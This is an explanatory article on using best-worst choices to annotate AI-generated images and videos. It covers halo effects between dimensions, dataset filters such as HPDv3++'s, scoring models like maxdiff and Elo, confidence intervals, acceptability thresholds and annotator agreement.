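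Six of the cheaper models then graded each competency in a separate call, without seeing their other grades. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. For this reason, some evaluation software, including the system in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), has the judge consider one criterion at a time by default. But *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) tested three language models that judged one dimension at a time, and found that their scores still depended heavily on the other dimensions in most settings.

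Sunkavalli also compared the models with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On one set, the humans' halo was 0.36 and 0.47, and the median for the models was 0.19. On the other, the humans' halo was 0.53 and 0.59, and the median for the models was 0.37. But the same raters had a halo of only 0 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the statistical model to the human grades alone, so the higher figures don't show that people are worse. The measured halo depends so much on the calculation that figures from different studies are not comparable.

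The closest evidence on best-worst choices comes from a study of words, Mohammad (2018), *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, which ran a separate best-worst task for each dimension. The scores for valence (how positive a word is) and dominance correlated at 0.46, compared with 0.72 for the same words in an older lexicon that used rating scales. Random error can't explain the older lexicon's higher figure, because it usually lowers correlations. Mohammad suspects that the older study's annotators did not fully understand how the dimensions differ. The two studies also worded their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't show that best-worst choices reduce halo by themselves.

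Two dimensions can also correlate highly because the qualities themselves are related. When Sulpizio and colleagues had people judge swear words on only one dimension per session, offensiveness and tabooness still correlated at 0.71 on average. Offensive words tend to be taboo, but a word such as "sex" can be taboo in some situations without being offensive.

Developers could separate halo from real correlation by having one annotator judge both dimensions for some sets, and two annotators judge one dimension each for others. With six pictures and unrelated dimensions, the same picture would be best on both in about 17% of sets. Suppose the figure is 25% with two annotators and 40% with one. The rise from 17% to 25% suggests that the qualities are correlated, and the rise from 25% to 40% suggests halo, though one annotator's personal taste might also explain some of the second rise.

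### The work each dimension adds

Every added dimension requires another answer for every set. Mohammad needed about 243,000 best-worst answers for valence, 259,000 for arousal and 276,000 for dominance. In the study by Sulpizio and colleagues, a laboratory with the longest word list needed at least 42 sessions per dimension, or 252 for all six. At up to 15 minutes each, 252 sessions take as much as 63 hours of participants' time. *VisionReward* split its dimensions into yes-or-no questions and needed about three million answers for 48,000 images, or more than 60 per image.

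Answering several questions about the same set saves time because the annotator looks at the outputs only once. Suppose six video clips take 60 seconds to watch and each best-worst choice takes another 15 seconds. Judging four dimensions after one viewing takes two minutes, while judging them in four separate sessions takes five. But halo is also most likely when the annotator judges every dimension after a single viewing. Using separate sessions for a small sample, as in the test above, would show whether the extra time is worth it.

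### HPDv3++ and its filter

HPDv3++, the June 2026 dataset behind *HPSv3++*, is a large example of judging text-following (faithfulness to the prompt) and aesthetics separately. The best and worst of the six pictures for each prompt formed a preference pair, meaning a preferred and a rejected output for the same prompt, unless annotators could not tell the pictures apart.

All six pictures came from the same model because developers would later use the reward model to compare pictures from a single model. Pairs from a strong and a weak model could also teach the reward model to recognise the stronger model's style rather than the better picture. The prompts covered more than 20 kinds of scene, with extra emphasis on sports, human activities and lettering. About 69% of the prompts were in English and 31% in Chinese.

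| Dimension | Pairs from annotators | Pairs after cleaning | Share kept | Accuracy of the finished reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-following | 145,000 | 95,000 | 66% | 88.1% |
| Aesthetics | 164,000 | 117,000 | 71% | 79.1% |

Annotators could tell the pictures apart more often on aesthetics, but the finished model predicted their aesthetic choices less well. This makes sense if people readily see differences in looks but disagree about which look is better.

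The paper's main text describes pairs "sampled from the six candidate images", but its appendix describes best and worst picks. If latent scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of six images are on average more than twice as far apart in score as two images drawn at random. An accuracy of 88% would therefore be less impressive if the pairs were best and worst picks than if they were random.

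Group leaders and technical staff checked the annotations by hand. The researchers then removed noisy prompts and duplicate pairs, and had two automatic judges check the labels. The judges were Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a model that processes both images and text, and HPSv3, the older reward model that the project aimed to improve. The researchers dropped a label only if both judges disagreed with the human annotator. The totals in the table combine all these steps, so they don't show how many labels the researchers dropped because of the two judges.

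This filter is more cautious than trusting either judge alone, but it can still remove many correct labels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 human labels are wrong, that each judge is right about 75% of the pairs, and that the judges' mistakes are independent. Both judges reject about 56 of the 100 wrong labels, because 0.75 × 0.75 × 100 ≈ 56. They also both reject about 56 of the 900 correct labels, because 0.25 × 0.25 × 900 ≈ 56. The share of wrong labels falls from 10% to about 5%, but half of the removed labels are correct. If the judges always made the same mistakes, they would reject 225 correct labels and only 75 wrong ones. An accuracy of 75% is realistic for HPSv3, which scored 73.3% on the text-following test pairs and 74.5% on the aesthetic ones.

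The correct labels that the filter removes come from pairs that HPSv3 misjudges, and these labels are especially useful for training a better model. The researchers built the dataset because HPSv3 often misjudges pictures from newer models. HPSv3 also gives each picture one overall score, so it may reject a correct text-following label because the more faithful picture is uglier. The filter may therefore remove pairs in which the two dimensions conflict. Qwen3-VL limits both problems because it judges each dimension separately and must also disagree with a label before the filter drops it.

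The test pairs went through the same filter, so the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. It would be safer to send the rejected pairs to a second human annotator and keep the ones they confirm. Some noise would remain either way, and the researchers acknowledge that it is likely when text-following and aesthetics conflict.

### The Seedance rule

*Seedance 1.0* (June 2025) handled conflicts during annotation by requiring that the video marked best on one dimension be no worse than the video marked worst when the two are compared on any other dimension. This rule is strict enough to reject both pairs from the bicycle pictures. The faithfulness pair, A over F, fails because A looks worse than F, and the visual quality pair, D over A, fails because D is less faithful.

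If the dimensions are independent, the best and worst videos on one dimension are just two random videos on any other. Either one is equally likely to be better, so the pair has a one-in-two chance of passing for each extra dimension. With D dimensions in total, the chance is

(1/2)^(D − 1)

which gives 50% for two dimensions, 25% for three and 12.5% for four. Ties raise these figures slightly, because the rule allows the best video to be merely equal on the other dimensions.

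Real dimensions are rarely independent. If scores on two dimensions are normally distributed, about 71% of best-worst pairs from sets of six would pass at a correlation of 0.3, about 84% at 0.5, and only about 29% at −0.3. Motion and stability in videos could plausibly correlate negatively, because a video with almost no movement has fewer chances to become unstable.

The rule is most useful in that situation. For example, the videos with the most vivid motion may also tend to have distorted limbs. If annotators mark those videos as best for motion, a reward model may learn to treat distorted limbs as a sign of good motion, and a video model trained on its scores would produce more distorted limbs. Under the rule, every preferred video is at least as stable as the rejected one. The rule is less necessary when dimensions are independent, because the preferred video is then more stable in about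 half of the pairs and less stable in the other half.

The drawback of this rule is that the data contain no trade-offs. A reward model for motion is never trained on a pair in which the video with better motion looks worse, so it could do well on the training pairs by partly judging looks. The rule thus builds a kind of halo effect into the data, even if the annotators' own judgments have none. *OneReward*, also from ByteDance, instead kept the conflicting labels because forcing a single verdict could mislead the model.

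*Seedance 1.0* does not explain what happens when a pair fails. Annotators might skip the set or look for another pair. Among the bicycle pictures, the acceptable pair with the widest gap in faithfulness is B and E. Choosing this pair would give the compromise picture a label, but to find it the annotator would have to compare many more pictures on both dimensions.

With two dimensions, we can get pairs without trade-offs from the best-worst choices alone, which takes less annotation. We pair the best picture on visual quality, D, with the worst on faithfulness, F. D looks better than every other picture, and F is less faithful than every other picture, so D beats F on both. This fails only if the same picture fills both roles, as A does when we pair the best on faithfulness with the worst on visual quality. With more than two dimensions, this method leaves the others unchecked.

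### Combining the dimensions

A developer who has to choose one picture, or train one model, needs to combine the dimensions. *Seedance 1.0* used three reward models: one for basics such as matching the prompt and keeping objects stable, one for motion, and one for the aesthetics of individual frames. *OneReward* used a single reward model and named the dimension in each question. Measuring accuracy on each dimension revealed a gap that an overall figure would have hidden. The model picked the preferred image for about 80% to 84% of test pairs on matching the prompt, but only 71% to 72% on aesthetics.

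*HPSv3++*, by contrast, trained one score on the pairs from both dimensions. For the bicycles, the model would learn that A beats F and that D beats A. Both labels hold if D scores above A and A above F, but the score no longer shows that A was the most faithful. Two labels contradict each other only if the best and worst pictures swap places between dimensions, which happens in one of 30 sets if the dimensions are unrelated. The researchers' user study also combined the dimensions, asking 12 people which of two images matched the prompt better and looked better overall. Images from the model trained with *HPSv3++* won 77.5% of the comparisons, but that figure doesn't show which dimension improved.

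Separate scores usually end up in a weighted sum. *OneReward* averaged the rewards for all dimensions during training, and *Seedance 1.0* used a linear combination when training the part of its system that sharpens videos. *VisionReward* also predicted people's overall preferences from a weighted sum of its many yes-or-no answers. If w is the weight of faithfulness, the total for a bicycle picture is

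w × faithfulness + (1 − w) × visual quality

D wins if w is below 1/2, B wins between 1/2 and 2/3, and A wins above 2/3. A weighted sum makes the same trade-off as an overall verdict, but the developer can see the weights and change them without new annotation. Equal weights are also a choice, and they can count a fault twice if it belongs to two dimensions, as garbled lettering does in *HPSv3++*. They also give a dimension that the reward model scores inaccurately as much influence as one it scores well.

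Developers can avoid weights by keeping every output that no other output beats on all dimensions, a set economists call the Pareto frontier. Among the bicycles, B beats C and E on both dimensions, and D beats F, which leaves A, B and D. With any sensible weights, one of these three would score highest, so developers can safely discard the others.

This works less well as the number of dimensions grows, because an output needs to excel at only one of them to stay on the frontier. With six outputs and independent dimensions, on average about 2.5 outputs remain for two dimensions, 3.7 for three and 4.7 for four. Single best-worst choices also reveal only part of the frontier. They show that A and D belong to it, since each is best at something, and that F does not. The developer needs scores for the unmarked pictures to find out whether B, C and E belong.

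## Turning choices into scores

To compare outputs across sets, researchers need to turn the choices into a score for each output. The simplest is the count score, which is the share of an output's appearances in which annotators picked it as best minus the share in which they picked it as worst. It ranges from −1 for an output that annotators always pick as worst to 1 for one they always pick as best.

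### Counting picks

Suppose one annotator judges the six bicycle pictures for faithfulness in six overlapping sets of four. As before, A is the most faithful and F the least. The annotator's only mistake is in the fourth set, where they overlook the crooked letter in B and pick B over A.

| Set | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, E, F | C | F |
| A, D, E, F | A | F |
| A, B, E, F | A | F |
| A, B, C, F | B | F |
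| A, B, C, D | A | D |
| B, C, D, E | B | E |

Every picture appears four times, which gives these counts:

| Picture | Best | Worst | Unmarked | Count score | Analytic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.51 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.51 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1.00 | −∞ |

The mistake does little harm, because A won its other three sets. Without the worst picks, D, E and F would all score zero. In the tutorial by Louviere and colleagues, one respondent's best picks also failed to separate two of the six weekend destinations, but their worst picks did.

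But D and E tie, although D is more faithful, because the count score doesn't account for which outputs each was compared with. The annotator marked D worst in a set with A, B and C, which are all more faithful than D. The annotator marked E worst in a set that included D, and so judged D better than E.

The last column of the table stretches the count score s with the formula

log((1 + s)/(1 − s))

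If we count each unmarked appearance as half a win and half a loss, an output with count score s has a win share of (1 + s)/2 and a loss share of (1 − s)/2, so the analytic score is the logarithm of its odds of winning. Raising the count score from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.85 to the analytic score, while raising it from 0 to 0.25 adds only 0.51. This makes sense because an output that already wins most of the time has to be much better to win even more.

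The formula gives plus or minus infinity for an output that annotators always pick as best or always as worst. An output that they never pick gets 0, the same as one that they pick equally often as best and worst. Four appearances are too little evidence to give F a score of minus infinity. One remedy is to give each output an imaginary best pick and an imaginary worst pick, which puts F at −1.61 and lowers A to 1.10. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes software with a similar remedy, which adds comparisons with a hypothetical item. This keeps every score finite but pulls the scores slightly towards each other.

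Infinite scores are rare with more data. In *Calculating Aggregate Scores*, a guide to the bwsTools scoring package, 13 political issues each appear 1,400 times. Respondents picked health care as the most important issue 731 times and as the least important 125 times, so its count score is 0.43 and its analytic score is 0.93. They picked media bias as the most important 124 times and as the least important 808 times, so its analytic score is −1.07.

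Researchers should keep the best and worst counts as well as the difference between them. In the same data, crime (286 best, 282 worst) and taxes (386 best, 350 worst) both have count scores close to zero. But respondents marked crime as best or worst in 41% of its appearances and taxes in 53%, which suggests that they disagreed more about taxes. Likewise, if many annotators mark a picture as best and many mark it as worst, its style may divide them.

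### Two models of the choice

A choice model gives the probability of each possible answer, given the outputs' latent scores. Researchers then look for the scores that make the actual answers most probable. Unlike counts, this method accounts for which other outputs each output was compared with.

Let u be an output's latent score, the V of the earlier formula. If the random errors follow a particular bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that output i is the best in its set is

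exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_k)

where the sum runs over all outputs in the set. This is the logit rule, which McFadden derived. With three outputs whose latent scores are 1, 0 and −1, it gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

There are two main ways to add the worst pick. Marley, Flynn and Louviere (2008), in *Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice*, define the maxdiff model, in which the probability of picking i as best and j as worst is proportional to the exponential of the difference between their latent scores:

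P(i best, j worst) = exp(u_i − u_j) / Σ exp(u_k − u_l)

Here the sum runs over every possible choice of one output as best and a different output as worst. The same probabilities result if an annotator picks the best by the logit rule, separately picks the worst by the same rule with the signs reversed, and redoes both picks whenever they are the same output.

In the sequential model, the annotator first picks the best output and then picks the worst from the rest:

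P(i best, j worst) = exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_k) × exp(−u_j) / Σ exp(−u_l)

The second sum leaves out i. The two models give different probabilities for the same latent scores:

| Best pick | Worst pick | Maxdiff | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The correct answer is less likely under the sequential model. To raise its probability to 0.54, the latent scores would have to be about 16% further apart. The two models will therefore usually give the same order of outputs but different distances between them, so scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other. The models' names make them easy to confuse. *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (De Palma and Kilani, 2023) describes the sequential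 formula as the "MaxDiff model" that most software packages use.

Under the maxdiff model proper, the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together is

Σ (best_i − worst_i) u_i − Σ log(sum for each set)

The annotator's answers enter only through each output's best count minus its worst count. The second part depends on the sets and the latent scores, but not on the answers. Louviere and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the counts and skip the regression, which is reasonable when the sets are balanced. The sets in the bicycle example are unbalanced. D and E have equal counts, but the model puts D above E because D faced stronger rivals.

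The example also shows how a choice model can fail with little data. F never beats anything, so its latent score falls without limit. E beats only F, so it has the same problem, as do D and C in turn. Only the distance between A and B is finite (log 2, or about 0.69), because A beat B twice and B beat A once. To keep the other distances finite, the model needs the same kind of imaginary comparisons as the analytic score.

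### Whether worst choices mirror best choices

Both models assume that annotators use one latent score for both picks, reversing its sign for the worst. This is awkward in theory, because De Palma and Kilani prove that if both picks come from an annotator's single ranking, they cannot both follow the logit rule unless all the items are equally likely to be picked as best.

The conflict can be small in practice, though. For the three outputs with latent scores 1, 0 and −1, an annotator who ranks from the top by the logit rule puts the weakest output last 70% of the time, while one who picks the worst directly by the reversed rule chooses that output 67% of the time.

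Experiments have given mixed results on whether people use the same information to pick the best and the worst. Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The Best of Times and the Worst of Times Are Interchangeable*, asked participants for the best option, the worst option or both. One experiment was about judging areas and the other about features of mobile phones. Options that people often picked as best were rarely picked as worst, and asking for both did not change either choice. A model that also used response times fitted well when the researchers treated best and worst as opposite ends of one dimension.

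*Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks* used data from a national survey about hair care and reached the opposite conclusion. Respondents were more likely to pick the worst option first, and they were surer about what they liked least than about what they liked most. The differences between latent scores were therefore larger for worst picks. Similarly, for the texts on biodiversity, a human annotator and GPT-4 agreed more often on the worst text than on the best.

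Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the stability of utility parameters*, also found that best and worst picks gave different estimates in three surveys where people chose among options with several attributes. In one survey, the same people also ranked options by repeatedly picking the best of those that remained, and the two methods produced very similar rankings. The researchers attribute the differences in the estimates to their statistical model rather than to people's behaviour. So the order of the outputs is probably more reliable than the distances between their scores.

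*Are Best and Worst Choices Inconsistent?* reports that 114 of 119 studies in agricultural and environmental economics assumed, without checking, that best and worst choices were consistent. Its case study suggests that inconsistency may affect only some respondents, and that researchers can mistake ordinary differences in taste for inconsistency.

For AI outputs, the assumption seems safer for faithfulness than for visual quality. When judging faithfulness, an annotator can count the errors in each picture and use that count to pick both the best and the worst. When judging visual quality, an annotator might pick the worst picture because of a malformed hand and the best because of beautiful lighting. A developer can test for this by fitting scores to the best picks and the worst picks separately. If the two sets of scores rank the outputs clearly differently, a single score per output loses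 information.

### Updating scores one comparison at a time

Researchers can go through the answers in sequence and adjust the scores after each comparison, instead of fitting all the answers at once. In *Scoring best-worst data in unbalanced many-item designs*, Hollis adapted several such methods for pools of thousands of words.

The best known is Elo, the rating system for chess players. Every output starts at 1,000 points, and each implied pair counts as a match, so one choice among four outputs gives five matches. Before each match, the current ratings R give output i an expected result of

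1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

After a match, each picture's rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K is a step size here, not the number of outputs in a set, and Hollis set it to 30. A surprising result changes the ratings more than an expected one. If two pictures both have 1,000 points, the winner gains 15 and the loser drops 15. If a picture with 1,200 points plays one with 1,000, it gains only about seven for a win but drops about 23 for a loss.

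The final ratings depend on the order of the matches, because later results count more than earlier ones. This is useful for chess players, whose strength changes over time. A picture's quality doesn't change, so Hollis recommends shuffling the matches many times, typically 100, and averaging the ratings.

*Why rate when you could compare?* shows how much averaging over orders helps. Participants compared 82 images for physical strength, and the researchers scored the comparisons with Elo and with the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice model for pairs. Elo ratings from a single order of the comparisons correlated with the Bradley–Terry scores at 0.95. Averaging over 100 orders raised the correlation to more than 0.999, and 1,000 orders brought practically no further gain.

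Rescorla–Wagner scoring uses a rule that psychologists devised to describe how animals learn to expect an event after a signal. The rule moves an expectation part of the way towards what happens. In the original version, several signals that occur together share one expectation. Value scoring is similar but gives each output its own expectation, between 0 and 1. A win moves it towards 1 and a loss towards 0. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, a picture at 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a win, while a picture at 0.9 rises only to 0.91. Unlike Elo, value scoring in this simple form doesn't account for the rival's strength, so D would gain as much from beating F as from beating A.

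Hollis compared the methods on simulated choices, where the true scores were known. Value scoring generally recovered those scores best, but other methods were sometimes better, depending on how noisy the choices were and how the true scores were distributed. Hollis also applied the methods to real judgements of 1,040 words on four dimensions, and tested how well the resulting scores predicted the time people take to recognise a word. Value scoring predicted this best for three dimensions and the analytic score for the fourth, but the differences were so small that any of the methods would have done.

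They differ even less when the sets are balanced. For the 13 political issues, bwsTools reports a correlation of 0.9995 between Elo ratings and analytic scores. The guide recommends Elo for pools of perhaps 150 items, where showing each person a balanced design would take too many questions. With random sets, some outputs are compared with stronger alternatives than others are. Unlike counts, Elo and fitted choice models both correct for this, so Elo's main attraction is that it is easy to run and can accept new comparisons at any time.

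No scoring method can make up for showing each item too few times. *Adding volition to word processing* used value scoring for 80,000 English words and expressions, which people judged in sets of six by how useful they are to know. The scores were still coarse after each item had appeared six times, and much finer after 18. The reason can be seen in count scores, which can take only 13 different values after six appearances but 37 after 18.

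### Why implied pairs are not separate votes

Developers may be tempted to convert every best-worst choice into its implied pairs and feed these into a Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that i beats j is

exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j))

This conversion, which statisticians call rank breaking, is convenient because software for pairs is easy to find. But the model treats each pair as a separate judgement. If an annotator accidentally clicks the wrong picture as the best of six, that one mistake adds five wins for that picture to the data.

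The first consequence is false certainty. Suppose all the outputs in sets of K are equally good, so that annotators pick at random. An output gets K − 1 wins if it is best, K − 1 losses if it is worst, and one of each if it is unmarked. The variance of its wins minus losses is 2(K − 1)²/K per set. If the same number of pairs were independent, the variance would be 2(2K − 3)/K. The true variance is larger by a factor of

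(K − 1)² / (2K − 3)

which is 1.8 for sets of four and 2.8 for sets of six. The model's standard errors are then only about 75% of their proper size for sets of four, and 60% for sets of six. A developer who relies on them will find too many "significant" differences between outputs.

The second consequence is bias, which doesn't disappear with more data. Suppose annotators rank four pictures in their heads according to the Plackett–Luce model, picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time by the logit rule. Suppose also that picture A is three times as likely to be picked first as each of the other three, which are equally good.

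A ranks above B in 75% of the full rankings, or three to one. But in 15% of the rankings, A and B are both in the middle, with A ahead in 10% and B ahead in 5%, and the developer never sees these comparisons. In the remaining rankings, A is ahead in 65% and B in 20%, which is 3.25 to one. The Bradley–Terry model would overstate A's lead however many annotators took part, because A's lead is smaller in the missing comparisons than in the others.

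The error is small in this example, but it can be larger for other kinds of partial ranking. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) showed that only some ways of breaking full rankings into pairs lead to the correct scores as the data grow. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) extended this analysis to a wider range of ranking models.

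*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives the rule for partial rankings under the Plackett–Luce model. An item is a separator if every other item is known to rank either above or below it, with at least one below. Only comparisons between a separator and the items below it are safe, and all the comparisons for one separator must have equal weight.

In a best-worst choice among four or more outputs, only the best output is a separator. The unmarked outputs don't qualify because their order is unknown, and the worst doesn't because nothing ranks below it. So the safe pairs are those in which the best output beats each of the others. The pairs in which an unmarked output beats the worst cause the bias. Following the rule would mean discarding those pairs, and with them most of what the annotator revealed by picking the worst.

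Developers don't need to break the choices into pairs. Khetan and Oh address cases where the exact calculation is too slow because it adds up an enormous number of possible rankings. For a best-worst choice among six outputs, the middle four can be in only 24 orders, which a computer can add up instantly. The maxdiff and sequential models are even simpler. If a developer has to use software for pairs, the scores may be good enough for a rough ranking, but the developer should calculate the standard errors another way.

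### How certain the scores are

Bootstrap resampling is a simple way to get better standard errors. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original annotations, with some included several times and others left out, and recomputes the scores. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of an output's scores form its confidence interval.

The unit that the researcher draws matters. Drawing whole annotators, with all of their answers, shows how much the scores would change with a different group of people. Drawing whole sets treats an annotator's answers as unrelated, even though a preference such as disliking dark pictures affects every set that annotator judges. Drawing implied pairs has the same problem, and would also repeat the mistake of treating them as separate votes.

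Suppose ten annotators each see a picture ten times, and answers from the same annotator correlate at 0.1. The variance of the picture's score is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be with 100 uncorrelated answers, so the standard error is 38% larger. With only two or three annotators, resampling them gives the researcher very little information, and only recruiting more people can fix this.

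Adding the same number to every latent score in a choice model leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the researcher has to fix the scale, for example by setting the score of one output, the reference, to zero. The reference then has no standard error, and the other outputs' standard errors depend on how well the data measure the reference. Turner and colleagues use quasi standard errors, which give intervals that stay the same whichever output is the reference.

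Developers often care more about ranks than scores. In the data on political issues, crime scored 0.006 and corruption −0.047, each with a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is too small to conclude that crime ranks higher. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) gives a method for assigning each item a set of plausible ranks instead of one. The version for choice data uses only the top pick from each set of items, so it would leave out the worst picks in best-worst data.

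### Differences between annotators

An average score can hide opposite tastes among judges, and a confidence interval doesn't reveal them. Turner and colleagues let researchers divide the judges by known characteristics, such as age or profession, when the groups' scores differ. If the relevant characteristic is unknown, researchers can use a latent class model, which groups judges who make similar choices.

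Campbell and Erdem (2015) found that people's choices depended on where an item appeared on the screen, and more so when they picked the most trustworthy institution than when they picked the least trustworthy. An earlier version of the study, *Position bias in best-worst scaling surveys* (Campbell and Erdem, 2014), recommends adding a constant for each position to the model and combining this with latent classes, since not everyone has the same position bias. Showing the outputs in a random order is easier, and it stops the bias from favouring any particular output, though it doesn't remove the bias from individual answers.

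Computing separate scores for each annotator requires many answers per person. A comparison by Bryan Orme, listed in Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff (best/worst) scaling*, found that counts gave reasonable averages for a population but imprecise scores for individuals. Hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's scores partly from their own answers and partly from everyone else's, did better. It relies more on the others' answers when the person has answered few questions. Sawtooth sells software for this, but the principle is standard statistics. The method would help identify which annotators differ, though most projects only need the average.

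### Telling good from merely better

Best-worst choices are purely relative, so the scores are too. Each choice adds one best pick and one worst pick, so if every output appears equally often, the count scores average zero whether the pictures in the pool are excellent or terrible.

Sulpizio and colleagues point out that the least offensive word in a list gets a low offensiveness score even if the whole list is highly offensive, so they added filler words representative of each language. In a demonstration of the same problem listed by Sawtooth Software, Orme split 30 items into the best 15 and the worst 15 and had different people judge each half, so no best-worst choice connected the two.

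This matters to a developer who scores a new model's pictures this month and wants to compare them with last month's. Anchor items, which appear in both pools, make this comparison possible. Suppose an anchor picture has a latent score of 0.4 in the first pool and −0.6 in the second. The second pool is better by 1.0, so the developer adds 1.0 to all of its scores. The count score isn't suitable for this shift because it can't go above 1. Several anchors are better than one because the developer can check whether distances on the two scales match. If they don't, a single shift isn't enough.

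An anchor can also mark a standard. If experts agree that a picture is just good enough to publish, annotators can judge it along with the others, and every picture that scores higher passes. But for faithfulness, annotators would usually need an anchor for each prompt, because it is harder to compare how well two pictures match their prompts when one shows a bicycle and the other a mountain lake.

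The alternative is a threshold question, which asks annotators directly whether outputs are acceptable. Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers (2021), in *Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling*, tested four versions. Respondents saw nine items in 12 sets of three and answered one of these questions:

- after each set, whether all, some or none of the items were acceptable;
- after each set, how many of the items were acceptable;
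- after each set, whether the unmarked item was acceptable;
- after all the sets, whether each of the nine items was acceptable.

The model estimates the threshold together with the scores and shifts the scale so that the threshold is at zero. Items above zero are acceptable, and items below it are not.

In the first study, 496 people chose organisations they would be likely to donate to, and some of their choices led to real donations. On average, only two of the nine organisations were above the threshold. In the second, 306 people judged nine ways to protect the environment, using the first three versions of the question. All nine were above the threshold. With the first version, eating less meat came last, but the average respondent was still rather likely to do it, which best-worst choices alone would not have shown.

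All the versions in each study put the same items above the threshold. They took about the same time and seemed equally easy, but people answered some more consistently than others. In the first study, respondents classified 92% of the organisations consistently across sets when asked about the unmarked item, 89% when the choices were all, some or none, and 82% when asked how many items were acceptable. In the second study, the figures were 89%, 85% and 74%. Beisecker and colleagues therefore recommend asking only about the unmarked item.

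That works well for sets of three but not for sets of six, which have four unmarked outputs. Asking whether all, some or none are acceptable is also less informative for larger sets. If an annotator answers "some" about six pictures, the best is acceptable and the worst is not, but each of the other four could be either. Based on his tests, which Sawtooth Software summarises, Kevin Lattery advised against this question for six or more items and doubted that it would work well for five. Asking about each item directly did better in his simulations. With real people and sets of four, the two approaches gave similar results, though the direct answers depended more on which other items were in the pool.

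For a large pool of AI outputs, the best option is probably to ask annotators directly whether each output in a sample is acceptable. The scores already rank the outputs, so the developer only needs to find the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable. Several annotators could judge perhaps 50 outputs from across the range, with more taken from near the likely cut-off. They would still disagree about what counts as acceptable, as they do with absolute scores, but this would affect only the cut-off and not the order of the outputs.

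## Checking whether the labels are consistent

Scores can look precise even if the annotators clicked at random, so a developer should check the choices behind them. There are four separate questions:

- Does an annotator who sees the same six bicycles again make the same choice?
- Do different annotators make the same choice?
- Would a new round of annotation produce the same scores?
- Do the scores measure the intended quality?

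Different checks of consistency can give different results. Two annotators with different tastes may each repeat their own choices and still disagree with each other. Scores can reproduce well even when annotators often disagree about individual sets. And if everyone picks the prettiest picture when asked about faithfulness, the scores will reproduce well but measure prettiness instead of faithfulness.

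### Agreement by chance

Suppose two annotators each mark the best and worst of six pictures at random. Whatever the first annotator picks, the second has 30 equally likely answers:

| Second annotator's answer | Answers out of 30 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same best and same worst | 1 | 3.3% |
| Same best, different worst | 4 | 13.3% |
| Different best, same worst | 4 | 13.3% |
| One annotator's best is the other's worst | 9 | 30% |
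| No picture in common | 12 | 40% |

The two therefore pick the same best picture in one of six cases, and the same worst picture equally often. In one of the nine contradictory answers, the best and worst pictures swap places.

A chance-corrected coefficient measures how far annotators get from this baseline towards perfect agreement:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

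The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Suppose two annotators pick the same best picture in 50% of sets, the same worst picture in 65%, and both in 40%. The coefficient is 0.40 for the best picks, 0.58 for the worst picks and 0.38 for both picks together. Developers should report the best and worst picks separately, because the combined figure doesn't show that these annotators agree more on the worst picture.

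It also helps to report the share of contradictions, meaning sets where one annotator's best picture is another's worst. If annotators rarely give the same full answer but almost never contradict each other, they are probably choosing between pictures that are nearly equal. A contradiction rate close to 30% is about what guessing would produce.

The baseline of one in six assumes that every picture is equally likely to win. Suppose each set contains one picture from each of six image models, and both annotators pick the same model's picture as best in 60% of sets and each of the others in 8%. They would then agree by chance in about 39% of sets, because 0.6² + 5 × 0.08² ≈ 0.39. Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient for two annotators, uses this higher baseline. With 50% agreement, it is only 0.18, compared with 0.40 under the one-in-six baseline. The lower figure measures only how much the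 annotators agree about individual sets beyond sharing a favourite model.

Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but allows missing answers and any number of annotators. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Two annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning differed by at most one point in 81.5% of comparisons, yet alpha was only 0.329. Two people choosing among five points at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

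### Asking the same question twice

The simplest way to test an individual annotator's consistency is to repeat a set. MacKenzie, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Unique and shared partner priorities for supporting engagement in knowledge mobilization*, asked 127 people which factors mattered most and least to them when they helped put research on children's pain into practice. One set of five factors appeared twice. Both picks stayed the same in 42.5% of cases, one changed in 44.9%, and both changed in 12.6%.

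Random answers would match on both picks in 5% of cases and on exactly one pick in 30%. The participants were far more consistent, but they still changed about a third of their picks within one short survey. Annotators who check the spelling on a sign should be more consistent than people weighing personal priorities. If they aren't, the pictures may be too similar or the instructions unclear.

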